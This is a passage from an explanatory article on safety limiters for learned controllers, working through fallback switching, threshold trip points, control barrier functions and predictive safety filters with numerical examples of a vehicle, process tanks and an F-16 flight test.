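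Sha doubts that diversity alone is enough. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on the 2001 paper, summarises Sha's argument that reliability depends mainly on having a simple and reliable core component, not on the degree of diversity. The Boeing 777 uses both approaches, with triple-triple redundancy against hardware faults and the older, simpler controller against faults in the complex software. With learned controllers, voting alone may also leave the system without any component whose behaviour engineers fully understand.

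Risk controls can also be inside the AI model, and the technical report treats these separately from the architecture around the model. They include training on deliberately disturbed inputs, so that small disturbances have less effect, and removing unused parts of the network. The report ranks an architecture that can tolerate a failure above improving the quality of the AI alone. External controls are also easier to assess by established methods. The University of York describes the automated off switch as a classical engineering approach that regulators already know, although it becomes more complicated if the learned system can adapt while operating.

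### When there is no safe state to stop in

A train can stop and remain on the track for hours without further commands. Its limiter can therefore respond to almost any doubtful command by braking, and the main drawback is delay. A stopped train is safe from most hazards, with exceptions such as a fire in a tunnel.

Blocking a command is safe for some other machines too. Sha describes a pump that lets a patient request painkillers after surgery by pressing a button. Too much of the drug could be lethal, and nobody can verify the patient's judgement. If the pump refuses a request, the patient may be in pain for longer but will not receive an overdose.

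An aeroplane in flight is different, because it keeps moving when its controller sends nothing. The limiter could hold the control surfaces where the last command left them, but this may prolong a dive. Setting the surfaces to neutral is also a command, and it may be the wrong one. The upright pendulum is a simpler case, since it falls over if its motor receives no voltage. The University of York uses the term "state of minimum risk" in discussing such systems, which are safe only while they keep operating.

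The fallback for these machines has to actively control them and bring them into a state they can maintain. Besides the circling aeroplane, Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft following a safe orbit. Both keep moving, but each can repeat the same path without getting closer to harm. If fuel is limited, this only works for a while, so the aircraft still needs somewhere to land.

An intervention can itself also be dangerous. The requirements for Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, when a sudden climb could cause an accident. It must also stay inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection but avoids a violent manoeuvre based on false information.

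### When may the learned controller resume?

If the fallback returns control as soon as the danger is over, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Suppose the vehicle has a speed limit of 20 m/s, and the network constantly commands +3 m/s². At the limit, the fallback brakes at −6 m/s² for one 0.1 s cycle, which reduces the speed to 19.4 m/s. The network then takes two cycles to return to 20 m/s, and the fallback brakes again. The vehicle jerks between acceleration and full braking more than three times a second.

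Engineers call this chattering. It can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable, and it may also be unsafe. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable if the designer does not handle the switching properly.

One remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for taking control away from the network and giving it back. If the fallback keeps control until the speed is below 15 m/s, the cycle of braking and accelerating takes 2.7 seconds instead of 0.3. The cycle still repeats, because the network's commands would still push the speed past the limit. In the pendulum experiment, the fallback took over at an index of 1 and returned control only below 0.1. The index grows with the square of the distance from balance, so the pendulum had to come back to within about a third of the distance at which the fallback took over.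 The researchers chose 0.1 from experience, not by calculation.

Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, which keeps a controller in control for a set period after it takes over so the disturbance from the last switch can die down. Jäger and colleagues describe this as one of two established ways to guarantee stability under switching. The other is to prove that a measure of the machine's energy decreases at every switch.

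Sending the nearest safe command would avoid the problem in the speed-limit example, since the limiter would hold the vehicle at 20 m/s with a command of 0. Hobbs and colleagues present smooth output as an advantage of this method, but Jäger and colleagues list chattering among its weaknesses, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off. Both can be correct. If the limiter corrects the speed within a single cycle, it allows +1 m/s² at a measured speed of 19.9 m/s but requires −1 m/s² at 20.1 m/s, so sensor noise of 0.1 m/s would make the command jump back and forth.

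Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the condition that triggered the switch no longer holds, from latched designs, which return it only when a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is no longer on course to hit the ground. F3269 recommends that designers prevent frequent switching, but requires them to prevent harmful jolts during a switch.

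A safe state does not show that the learned controller has recovered. The pendulum's monitor checks only the state before it returns control, so a network with a lasting fault could cause the same problem repeatedly. In F3269's description of a successful recovery, the complex controller's output must also return within the threshold. If the fault may be in the computer, a latched design can keep the fallback in control until a person has supervised a reset.

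## When is a simple threshold enough?

A threshold is a fixed bound on a command, its rate of change or a measured quantity. A limiter based on a threshold needs very little computation because each check is a single comparison, and an inspector can read the whole rule in one line. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, says that many AI components will need a protective layer of deterministic rules to keep them within safe limits. Whether thresholds can provide that layer depends mostly on what the machine continues to do after the limiter acts.

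### What a threshold can bound

Clipping limits the command itself, so it works when the command does the harm directly. A cap on a motor's torque can protect a gearbox, for example, because excess torque breaks the teeth at once. A cap of +1 m/s² did not save the vehicle 36 metres from the obstacle. A cap of zero would not save it either, because the vehicle would coast on at 20 m/s and hit the obstacle 1.8 seconds later.

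A bound on the command's rate of change prevents sudden jumps. The vehicle's network can go from −6 to +3 m/s² in one cycle, and a limit of 1 m/s² per cycle would spread this change over nine cycles. But the designer has to exempt the fallback controller. If the same limit applied to emergency braking, a vehicle moving at 20 m/s and accelerating at 3 m/s² would travel 16 metres in the 0.8 seconds before the brakes were fully on, and would take 45 metres to stop instead of 33.

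A trip is a threshold on a measured quantity at which the limiter takes a preset action, whatever the controller is commanding. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a chemical plant in which language-model agents adjust the targets of conventional controllers. If the reactor reaches 348 K (75 °C), a rule that the agents cannot change or bypass stops the heating and starts emergency cooling. The agents can also only choose temperature targets between 325 and 340 K, but Vyas and Mercangöz warn that such ranges do not guarantee a safe outcome. In one simulated fault, the heater sticks at full output and keeps heating whatever the target is.

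Some trips use a rate or a combination of readings. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for a nuclear reactor design, lists trips for excessive core power, for neutron flux that changes too fast and for a low saturation margin, which measures how far the cooling water is from boiling. A fixed temperature limit could not replace the saturation margin, because the boiling point of water changes with pressure. Combinations can be much larger. Vyas and Mercangöz detect faults with two statistics computed from 42 measurements and controller outputs, and each statistic has a single fixed limit.

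### Working backwards from the harm

Suppose a learned controller heats a tank of oil that must never exceed 120 °C. A limiter that cuts the power at 120 °C acts too late, because the oil goes on warming. US nuclear regulations state the general principle, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021): the automatic action has to correct the situation before the quantity passes its safety limit. Engineers therefore start at the limit and subtract an allowance for everything that could bring the tank closer to it:

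trip point = safety limit − sensor error − (fastest rise × response time) − overshoot

The tank's sensor may read up to 2 °C too low. At full power the oil warms by 0.5 °C per second, and 6 seconds can pass between the oil reaching the trip point and the heater switching off. The hot heating element then warms the oil by up to another 5 °C.

120 − 2 − (0.5 × 6) − 5 = 110 °C

In the worst case, the sensor reads 110 °C when the oil is at 112 °C. The oil is at 115 °C when the heater switches off, and its temperature peaks at 120 °C.

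The main advantage of a threshold is that this calculation doesn't depend on the neural network. The network can't command more than full power, so 0.5 °C per second covers every command it might give, and the trip point remains valid after retraining.

But the numbers need evidence. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) lists typical response times for industrial equipment. A temperature sensor inside a thermowell, a protective tube, takes 5 to 40 seconds to respond, and the logic that processes its signal takes up to 1.5 seconds more. The tank's 6 seconds would suit a sensor at the fast end of that range. With a 40-second sensor and one second for the rest, the trip point would fall to 92.5 °C, which is too low if the process has to run at 100 °C.

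Estimating sensor error also takes some judgement. The standard that the NRC endorses calls for an estimate that covers the random error with 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level. How to treat drift between calibrations is more disputed. If a supplier quotes a drift of 0.25% of the instrument's range per six months and the plant recalibrates every 24 months, adding the four periods gives 1%, while taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.5%. For a thermometer with a range of 200 °C, the difference moves the trip point by one degree. Adding is safer because an instrument may keep drifting in the same direction.

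In fuel storage, a threshold can take up very little of a tank's capacity. In 2005, an overfilled petrol tank led to a huge explosion at the Buncefield depot in England. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, works through the example of a tank that overflows at 20 metres and fills at up to 1,200 m³ per hour. The trip takes two minutes to stop the flow, which includes time to close another valve if the first attempt fails. In that time, 40 m³ can enter and raise the level by 8 cm, so the trip point is 19.92 metres. The report adds that surges and thermal expansion may require a further allowance. An alarm 20 cm below the trip point gives the operator five more minutes, and the two margins together take up 28 cm of the tank's 20 metres.

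A simple calculation can also be too cautious. Chevron's *Process Safety Time* (2026) compares a static calculation sheet with dynamic simulation for two pressure vessels. For an inlet separator, the sheet gave 5.5 seconds between the failure and the hazard, and the simulation gave 15.3 seconds. For a suction scrubber, the figures were 4.6 and 6.0 seconds. The lower figures are safer, but a designer who relies on them may reject a trip that would act in time, or set its threshold so low that it interferes with normal operation.

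### Trips that nobody needed

Hysteresis keeps sensor noise from setting off a trip repeatedly. In Vyas and Mercangöz's reactor, the rule that trips at 348 K cannot be reset until the temperature is below 345 K. The gap between the two thresholds is called the deadband, and its size should match the noise. In an example from the International Society of Automation (ISA), a pressure signal has noise of just under 2%, so the right deadband is 2%. A deadband of 1% would let the alarm chatter, and one of 10% would keep it on until the pressure was back to normal.

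Designers can also require a reading to persist before the limiter trips. The OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* describes an electric motor that normally draws a large current for a moment when it starts. The same current over a longer period indicates a fault, so the alarm sounds only if the current stays high for a set time. In software, a counter can go up by one with each reading beyond the threshold and return to zero with any other, as in *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025). Vyas and Mercangöz require three consecutive readings, taken half a minute apart, to confirm a fault.

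A delay can remove a large share of false alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites results from an intensive care unit in which a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. But the delay adds to the response time. On the heated tank, a 14-second delay would require lowering the trip point from 110 to 103 °C, and a 19-second delay would require lowering it to 100.5 °C.

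Gould describes a way to have both a long delay and a fast trip. At a British refinery, spray water cools steam to 230 °C before it enters older pipes designed for at most 280 °C. If the high-pressure water supply fails, the control system may be able to compensate with a second supply. Recovering from an unnecessary shutdown could take several shifts, so Gould's design has two thresholds. When the steam reaches 280 °C, a five-minute timer starts, and the station shuts down only if the steam is still too hot when the timer ends. At 400 °C, the station shuts down immediately.

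The timer is safe because the pipe heats much more slowly than the steam. In a simulation of the high-pressure failure, without any action by the control system, the steam reached 280 °C after 44 seconds and levelled off at 393 °C, while the pipe wall took almost seven minutes to reach 280 °C. After the five-minute delay, Gould still had 72 seconds for a shutdown that should take 15 to 60 seconds. When both supplies failed, the steam passed 400 °C after 3 minutes 47 seconds, which left 79 seconds. Finding the rule's two numbers and its timer setting required a simulation of the whole steam system.

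### Why the vehicle is harder

The same formula works for the vehicle, with distances in place of temperatures. The limiter must start braking at a distance that covers the sensor error, the distance travelled during the response time, and the overshoot, which is the braking distance. A single figure of 5 °C covered the tank's overshoot in every case, but the vehicle's overshoot is v²/12 metres, so it grows with the square of the speed.

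Suppose an engineer finds in a test that the vehicle needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The engineer adds a margin and sets a simple rule that the vehicle brakes fully whenever the obstacle is within 40 metres.

| Speed | Braking distance at 6 m/s² | Result of braking from 40 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.1 m | Stops 37.9 m before the obstacle |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | Stops 6.7 m before the obstacle |
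| 30 m/s | 75 m | Hits the obstacle at 20.5 m/s |

At 30 m/s the rule fails. The vehicle hits the obstacle at 74 km/h, which is faster than it was going at the start of the engineer's test. At 5 m/s the rule is safe but impractical, because the vehicle stops almost 38 metres away and the fallback holds it there, so it could never join a queue at a traffic light.

A longer threshold distance would still not work at every speed. A threshold of 80 metres would be enough at 30 m/s, even if the network accelerated for one more cycle before the limiter reacted. But at 20 m/s the vehicle would brake at more than twice the distance it needs, and somewhat above 30 m/s it would still crash.

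A speed cap solves the safety problem, but it slows the vehicle even when the road is clear. With the 40-metre rule and a cap of 21 m/s, the vehicle always stops in time for a stationary obstacle that its sensors detect from at least 40 metres away. It also drives at 76 km/h on an empty motorway. If a bend or fog could hide an obstacle until it is 10 metres away, the fixed cap has to be about 10 m/s on every road. A 30-kilometre journey would then take 50 minutes, instead of 17 at 30 m/s.

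A single threshold on distance and speed helps only if it combines them correctly. A common choice is time to collision, the distance divided by the speed. If the limiter brakes when this drops below two seconds, the vehicle has 40 metres to stop at 20 m/s, which is enough, but 60 metres at 30 m/s, which is 15 metres too short. The distance at which the limiter brakes has to grow at the same rate as the braking distance, and calculating that requires an approximate physical model.

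A low speed cap also supports the warning in TR 5469 that a learned controller may end up imitating its limiter. With a cap of 10 m/s, even an excellent network would drive at exactly 10 m/s for most of an open road, which a single line of code could also do.

Clause 10.2.3 of that technical report also warns that a limit calculated from the current input is usually unsuitable for systems with dynamics, where the danger depends on a state that does not respond instantly to commands. The 40-metre rule fails for this reason, since the vehicle keeps moving after the command to brake. The heated tank is one exception. It also has dynamics, but its threshold works because 5 °C is enough to allow for them.

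### A drone and a drug dose

The University of York discusses two systems at opposite ends of this range. One is a drone, for which stall margins work well as thresholds. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, which happens if the aircraft flies too slowly for the lift it needs. Engineers can measure the stall speed in flight tests, and it does not depend on how the learned controller computes its commands.

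A single minimum speed is still not quite enough, because the stall speed rises when the drone banks. In a level turn banked at 60 degrees, the wing has to produce twice the usual lift, and the stall speed rises by about 41%. A drone that stalls at 15 m/s in straight flight would stall at about 21 m/s in that turn. The designer can set a maximum bank of 60 degrees and a minimum speed of 23 m/s, or make the minimum speed depend on the bank. The fixed limits rule out some slow flight that would be safe, but a drone that surveys fields at 30 m/s would rarely need it. The drone also loses height when it recovers from a near-stall, so it needs a minimum altitude.

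York's other case is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside check can catch only extreme errors in this case. Doctors treat sepsis partly with drugs that raise blood pressure, and the right dose varies greatly between patients. Suppose it ranges from 0 to 50 units. A threshold of 60 would stop a dose of 500, but it would allow a dose of 50 for a patient who needs 5. Lowering the threshold to 20 would block that error, but it would also block the higher doses that the sickest patients need.

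A limit on sudden changes in the dose would catch some further errors, but not a dose that drifts slowly in the wrong direction. The limiter also has no safe preset action. The painkiller pump could refuse a request, but stopping a blood-pressure drug may kill the patient. To judge a moderate dose, the limiter would have to assess the patient's condition, which is the task the hospital installed the learned system to do. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) point to the risks for patients and to the difficulty of showing regulators that such technology is safe. For sepsis, most of that difficulty remains even with a threshold.

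### When the numbers work out

A threshold is enough if engineers can measure the quantity that leads to harm and calculate the most that any command could change it before the limiter's action takes full effect. The machine must also still be able to do its job with the threshold set that far inside the safety limit. The fuel tank meets these conditions easily. The vehicle meets them only where it doesn't need to go fast. In a warehouse with a speed cap of 2 m/s, it can stop within 70 cm even after one more cycle of acceleration, so a fixed threshold of one metre would be enough.

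The preset action must also be safe, and it must happen. When the pressure in Vyas and Mercangöz's reactor gets too high, a trip commands the hydrogen vent to open fully, but one of their simulated faults restricts the vent to 20%. The pressure may then keep rising even though the trip's logic is correct. The heated tank's trip point works only if the heater is the only source of heat. If the oil began to react and heat itself, cutting the power would not stop the temperature from rising, and no fixed allowance for overshoot would be large enough.

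A learned controller can also change how often the safety trip has to act. The IET warns that an AI system may place more demands on a safety system, giving it more opportunities to respond incorrectly. Suppose the tank's trip fails once in every 100 demands. If the old controller reached 110 °C once in ten years, the oil would overheat about once in a thousand years. A network that has learned to run the tank at 109 °C, because hotter oil speeds up production, might reach the trip point every month. With the same trip and threshold, the oil would then overheat about once every eight years.

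## How can an approximate physical model set the limit?

An approximate physical model of how the vehicle moves lets the limiter adapt to the speed, which a fixed distance threshold cannot do. A very simple model of the distance *d* and the speed *v* is enough to start with. It treats the vehicle as a point that carries out every command exactly and can always brake at *b* = 6 m/s². It leaves out the tyres, air drag, slopes and the brakes' response time.

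### Predicting one cycle ahead

The limiter has to decide whether the network's command, an acceleration *a*, may reach the brakes and motor for one cycle of length *T*. During that cycle, the vehicle covers vT + aT²/2 metres, and its speed at the end is v + aT. If the fallback controller then brakes fully, the vehicle needs another (v + aT)²/(2b) metres to stop. The command is safe if the two distances together fit into the gap:

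vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d

The vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 36 metres from the obstacle, and the cycle is 0.1 seconds. The limiter blocks a command of +3 m/s² because the vehicle would then need 36.4 metres to stop. It allows coasting, after which the vehicle would need only 35.3 metres.

To find the strongest acceleration that would pass, replace ≤ with an equals sign and solve for the speed at the end of the cycle, w = v + aT. This gives a quadratic equation with the solution

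w = −bT/2 + √((bT/2)² + 2bd − bTv)

With these numbers, w is 20.196 m/s, so the limiter can allow about +1.96 m/s².

The rule checks only one cycle ahead, but it protects the vehicle for as long as the limiter runs. Any command that passes leaves at least the braking distance, so full braking is certain to pass in the next cycle. Putting a = −b into the rule reduces the left-hand side to v²/(2b), because braking for one cycle and then braking to a stop is the same as braking to a stop. So if the vehicle starts inside the safe set, the limiter always has a safe command to send, regardless of which safe commands the network chooses.

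Control engineers call a set with this property control invariant. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, treats invariance as the central idea of safety.

Passengers would dislike going from +1.96 m/s² to full braking in the next cycle, and the vehicle would have no spare distance to allow for an error.

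### Limiting how fast the spare distance shrinks

A gentler limiter keeps track of how much distance the vehicle has to spare:

h = d − v²/(2b)

This is the distance that would remain between the vehicle and the obstacle if full braking began immediately. At 36 metres and 20 m/s, it is 2.67 metres. Since *h* is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, it can serve as a barrier function. The limiter then restricts how quickly *h* may fall:

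dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the constant γ, a positive number in units of "per second". When *h* is large, it is allowed to fall quickly, but the permitted rate approaches zero as *h* does. Even if the network uses up the spare distance as fast as the condition allows, *h* decays exponentially and never becomes negative.

To turn this into a limit on the command, use the equations of motion. Distance falls at the rate *v*, and speed changes at the rate *a*, so

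dh/dt = −v − va/b = −v(1 + a/b)

Putting this into the condition and solving for *a* gives

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

At 36 metres and 20 m/s, γ = 1 per second requires the vehicle to brake at 5.2 m/s² or harder. With γ = 10, it may accelerate at up to 2.0 m/s².

The choice of γ therefore decides how early the limiter intervenes. Suppose the network constantly commands +3 m/s² as the vehicle approaches at 20 m/s. The limiter first reduces the command at 36.3 metres with γ = 10 and at 63.3 metres with γ = 1. With γ = 1, the braking builds up gradually, to about 2.6 m/s² after one second and 4.5 m/s² after two. A small γ gives a smoother ride and leaves more distance for errors, but it blocks many commands from which the vehicle could still have recovered. A good network might have used those commands to drive safely closer to other traffic.

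At γ = 0, the vehicle would have to brake fully even 500 metres from the obstacle. Some earlier methods had this defect. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem by Nagumo from the 1940s, which requires dh/dt ≥ 0 only on the edge of the set. Later researchers extended the requirement to the whole set, which made it much stronger than necessary. The term −γh relaxes this requirement away from the edge.

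In the worked example, the barrier condition with γ = 10 allows +2.0 m/s², slightly more than the +1.96 m/s² allowed by the one-cycle prediction. The condition assumes that the limiter corrects the command continuously, but the vehicle holds each command for 0.1 seconds. After one cycle at +2.0 m/s², the gap to the obstacle is 1.3 centimetres shorter than the vehicle's braking distance, so the vehicle will hit the obstacle at 0.4 m/s even under full braking.

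Schoellig and colleagues give a version for controllers that work in cycles, which compares *h* at the end of a cycle with *h* at the beginning. For the vehicle it is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γT)h

where γT may be at most 1. If it equals 1, the condition becomes h(next) ≥ 0, which is the stopping-distance rule again. That rule is therefore the least cautious barrier condition that is still safe, and every smaller γ adds caution.

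### Where a barrier function comes from

In the general definition by Ames and colleagues, *h* is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available command gives dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh. They show that a controller keeps the system in the safe set if it always picks such a command and its output varies smoothly enough with the state. The difficult part is finding an *h* for which such a command always exists.

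The obvious candidate for the vehicle is the distance itself, h = d. But then dh/dt = −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the condition gives no limit on the command. Ames and colleagues handle such cases with exponential barrier functions, which use further derivatives until the command appears. For the vehicle, one rule of this type is

a ≤ p²d − 2pv

where the designer chooses *p*. With p = 1 per second, the vehicle at 36 metres has to brake at only 4 m/s². If it follows the rule exactly, however, the required braking rises to 7.6 m/s² three-quarters of a second later, which its brakes cannot deliver. Nothing in the rule reflects how strong the brakes are.

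A more reliable method is to build *h* from a back-up manoeuvre that the machine can certainly perform. The designer predicts where the manoeuvre leads from the current state and defines *h* as the smallest safety distance along the way. If the manoeuvre is full braking, the vehicle's distance shrinks from *d* to d − v²/(2b) and stays there, so the method gives exactly the *h* used above. Full braking always satisfies the barrier condition because this *h* already includes the brake limit.

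For machines with dynamics, the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 recommends control-theoretic methods such as barrier functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition says that these methods determine an invariant set for a limited range of worst-case commands, and that these sets are typically conservative.

Inside the safe set, the vehicle's limiter lets *h* shrink in every cycle as long as it shrinks slowly enough, which fits the technical report's remark that barrier functions do not steer a machine back towards safer states. Ames and colleagues point out that the condition works differently outside the safe set, where *h* is negative, so −γ*h* is positive and *h* has to grow. If noise or a modelling error pushes the machine slightly over the edge, the limiter therefore drives it back.

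The machine may be physically unable to carry out the limiter's command. If *h* is calculated with the vehicle's full braking capacity, braking fully only keeps *h* constant, so the vehicle can never make up for a deficit. If the designer instead calculates *h* with braking of 5 m/s² when the brakes can deliver 6, the limiter intervenes earlier and has 1 m/s² in reserve to increase *h* again.

### The safe command nearest to the network's

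With a barrier function in place, the limiter can look for the command *u* that satisfies the condition and differs least from the network's command:

minimise ‖u − u(network)‖²
subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh, with u inside the actuator limits

The vehicle has only one command, so the limiter sends the smaller of the network's command and the barrier's bound. With γ = 1, the network commands +3 and the bound is −5.2, so the limiter sends −5.2.

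When a controller issues several commands, the barrier condition may limit only some of them. Suppose a small warehouse robot moves at whatever velocity its controller commands, and there is a wall half a metre to the east. Let *h* be the distance to the wall and γ be 1 per second. The network commands 1 m/s east and 1 m/s north. The barrier condition caps the eastward speed at γ*h*, or 0.5 m/s, but doesn't limit the northward speed, because moving north doesn't bring the robot closer to the wall. The nearest safe command is therefore 0.5 m/s east and 1 m/s north.

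This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and constraints that are linear in the unknowns. Small quadratic programs suit a limiter because a computer can solve them quickly, and this one has at most one solution. The barrier condition is linear if the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does for the vehicle, where dh/dt contains the acceleration only in the term −(v/b)a.

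The cycle-by-cycle version contains (v + aT)², so the constraint is no longer linear. The problem is still convex for the vehicle, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution. Schoellig and colleagues warn that other machines may produce a small non-convex problem, where this can happen.

These small problems can usually be solved fast enough. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) cites controllers based on quadratic programs that ran between 200 and 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars. An electric motor drive needs a far shorter cycle, but the limiter described in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) took at most 28 of the 150 microseconds available on such a drive.

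Wabersich and colleagues start from a convex invariant set that engineers have already calculated. Limiters based on such sets usually intervene only at the edge, like the stopping-distance rule. Their method turns the set into a barrier function by measuring how far the set would have to shrink for the current state to lie on its edge. The designer can then choose how early the limiter intervenes without inventing a new function.

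### When no command satisfies the condition

A quadratic program has no solution if its constraints cannot all be satisfied at once. The most common cause is a barrier function that requires more than the actuators can produce.

The 2016 paper begins with a popular rule of thumb for following distance, half the speedometer reading in metres, which amounts to 1.8 seconds of driving. As a barrier function, this is h = d − 1.8v. For the vehicle at 36 metres and 20 m/s, *h* is exactly zero, so it must not fall any further:

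−v − 1.8a ≥ 0, and therefore a ≤ −11.1 m/s²

The brakes can deliver only 6 m/s², so no available command satisfies the condition, for any γ. Yet the vehicle could still stop with 2.7 metres to spare. At 30 m/s the rule is too permissive, because it classifies a gap of 54 metres as safe when the vehicle needs 75 metres to stop.

In their first simulation of adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues put no limit on the force at the wheels, and the controller exceeded typical comfort limits for acceleration and braking. They then derived two new barrier functions from the braking force the car may use. One has a simple formula but excludes part of the safe set. The other is more complicated and describes the largest possible safe set if rolling resistance is negligible.

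They also treat reaching the car's cruising speed as a soft goal, which the program can miss at a penalty, and the safe distance as a hard constraint. The program therefore still has a solution when the two conflict.

Conflicts between two hard constraints are worse. If a car close behind makes any braking above 2 m/s² unsafe, and the obstacle ahead requires at least 4 m/s², the limiter has to break one of the constraints. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) reports such failures on a ground robot, where one of the methods tested violated its safety constraint 8 times in 100 trials because its quadratic program had no solution.

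A limiter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from completing its task. Suppose the warehouse robot's charging point is directly behind the wall. The network commands it to go east, and the limiter removes the eastward motion near the wall. No other motion is left, so the robot stands there until its battery is empty. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a controller guaranteed to reach its target may lose that guarantee once a limiter modifies its commands. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as limit cycles, in which a machine repeats the same motion forever.

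### Searching for a whole back-up plan

For some machines, nobody can write down a barrier function with a usefully large safe set. A predictive safety filter doesn't need one, because it searches for a complete path to safety in every cycle. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed a filter that any learning algorithm could send commands through to the machine.

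In each cycle, the filter searches for a sequence of *N* future commands. The model predicts the state after each command, and every predicted state must satisfy the constraints. The last state must also lie in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the machine safe forever. Among the sequences that meet these conditions, the filter picks the one whose first command is closest to the network's. It sends only this first command and repeats the search in the next cycle with new measurements.

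For the vehicle, the terminal set could be all states in which it is stationary in front of the obstacle. At 36 metres and 20 m/s, the search finds a plan that begins with +1.96 m/s² and continues with 34 cycles of braking. The first command is the same as before, because no back-up plan stops the vehicle in a shorter distance than full braking.

The example also shows that the filter can use a shorter planning horizon if the designer knows a larger safe set to use as the terminal set. If the plan must end at a standstill, a horizon of ten cycles is too short for any speed much above 6 m/s, so the filter would find no plan at 20 m/s even on an empty road. If the terminal set instead contains every state with d ≥ v²/(2b), a horizon of one cycle is enough, and the filter becomes the stopping-distance rule.

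If the search fails, the filter still has the plan from the previous cycle. The first command of that plan has already been applied, but the remaining commands still lead to the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter therefore repeats the search with a horizon one cycle shorter, for which a solution must exist if the model is exact. If searches keep failing, the horizon shrinks until the machine reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

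Predictions become less certain with every step. The 2018 method therefore surrounds the predicted path with a widening tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability. If the tube extends two metres around the vehicle's predicted stopping point, the plan must aim to stop at least two metres before the obstacle. Wabersich and Zeilinger tried the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without going past the upright position. The safety guarantee holds only at the chosen probability, and only if the tube is accurate.

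Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) later noted in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They added a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, because it allows constraint violations but penalises them. Its solution steers the machine back to where the original search works again.

Model predictive shielding is a variant that needs less computation because it omits the search. The limiter simulates running the network's command for one cycle and then a fixed back-up controller. If the simulated machine stays safe, the limiter passes the command. Otherwise, the back-up controller takes over, as in a Simplex architecture.

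### Computing time, guarantees and caution

Barrier functions and predictive filters differ in how much of the work is done at design time and how much the machine does while running. Schoellig and colleagues compare both with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the machine cannot avoid entering one.

| Method | Work before operation | Work in each cycle | Safe set |
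|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Very heavy, on a grid of all states | Very little, using stored values | The largest possible, up to grid errors |
| Barrier function | Finding a valid function, which may be hard | One small optimisation problem | Usually smaller than the largest possible |
| Predictive safety filter | Finding a terminal set, which may be small | A search over the whole horizon | Grows with the horizon |

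All three methods guarantee safety only if the machine's behavior matches the model to within the errors the designer allowed for. They differ more in how much computation they need. With 100 grid points for each state variable, reachability needs 10,000 points for the vehicle's two state variables, which a computer can handle easily. A model with eight state variables would need 10¹⁶.

The predictive filter shifts work to the machine's own computer. Its search is a quadratic program if the equations of motion are linear and flat surfaces bound the constraints and the terminal set. Otherwise it is usually a non-convex problem over dozens of steps, and the computer may not solve it in time. A barrier function is quick to use, but *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) stresses how hard it is to find one with a large safe set for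 a nonlinear machine. The paper combines the two approaches by starting with a barrier function that has a small safe set and enlarging that set by predicting a back-up controller's path.

An F-16 has flown with a limiter of this mixed kind. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes its model, which has eight state variables, treats the aircraft as a point and neglects wind. The back-up manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. In flight, the limiter predicted this turn from the current state and calculated how close the aircraft would come to the limits, which gave the value of *h*.

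The limiter then mixed two commands instead of solving an optimisation problem:

u = (1 − λ) × u(pilot) + λ × u(back-up), with λ = e^(−βh)

Far from the limits, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge, λ is 1 and the back-up manoeuvre has full control. For the vehicle at 36 metres, with β = 0.1 per metre, λ would be 0.77, and blending +3 and −6 m/s² would give −3.9 m/s². The constant β plays a similar role to γ. Blending, which ASTM's standard rules out, avoids calculating the derivatives of *h*, which takes a lot of computation for a model of this size.

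A human pilot, not a learned controller, flew the tests in September 2024 and tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a 22,700-foot ceiling and then dive below an 18,700-foot floor, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. The limiter completed all 14 test points over five flights.

### Two cars in a lane

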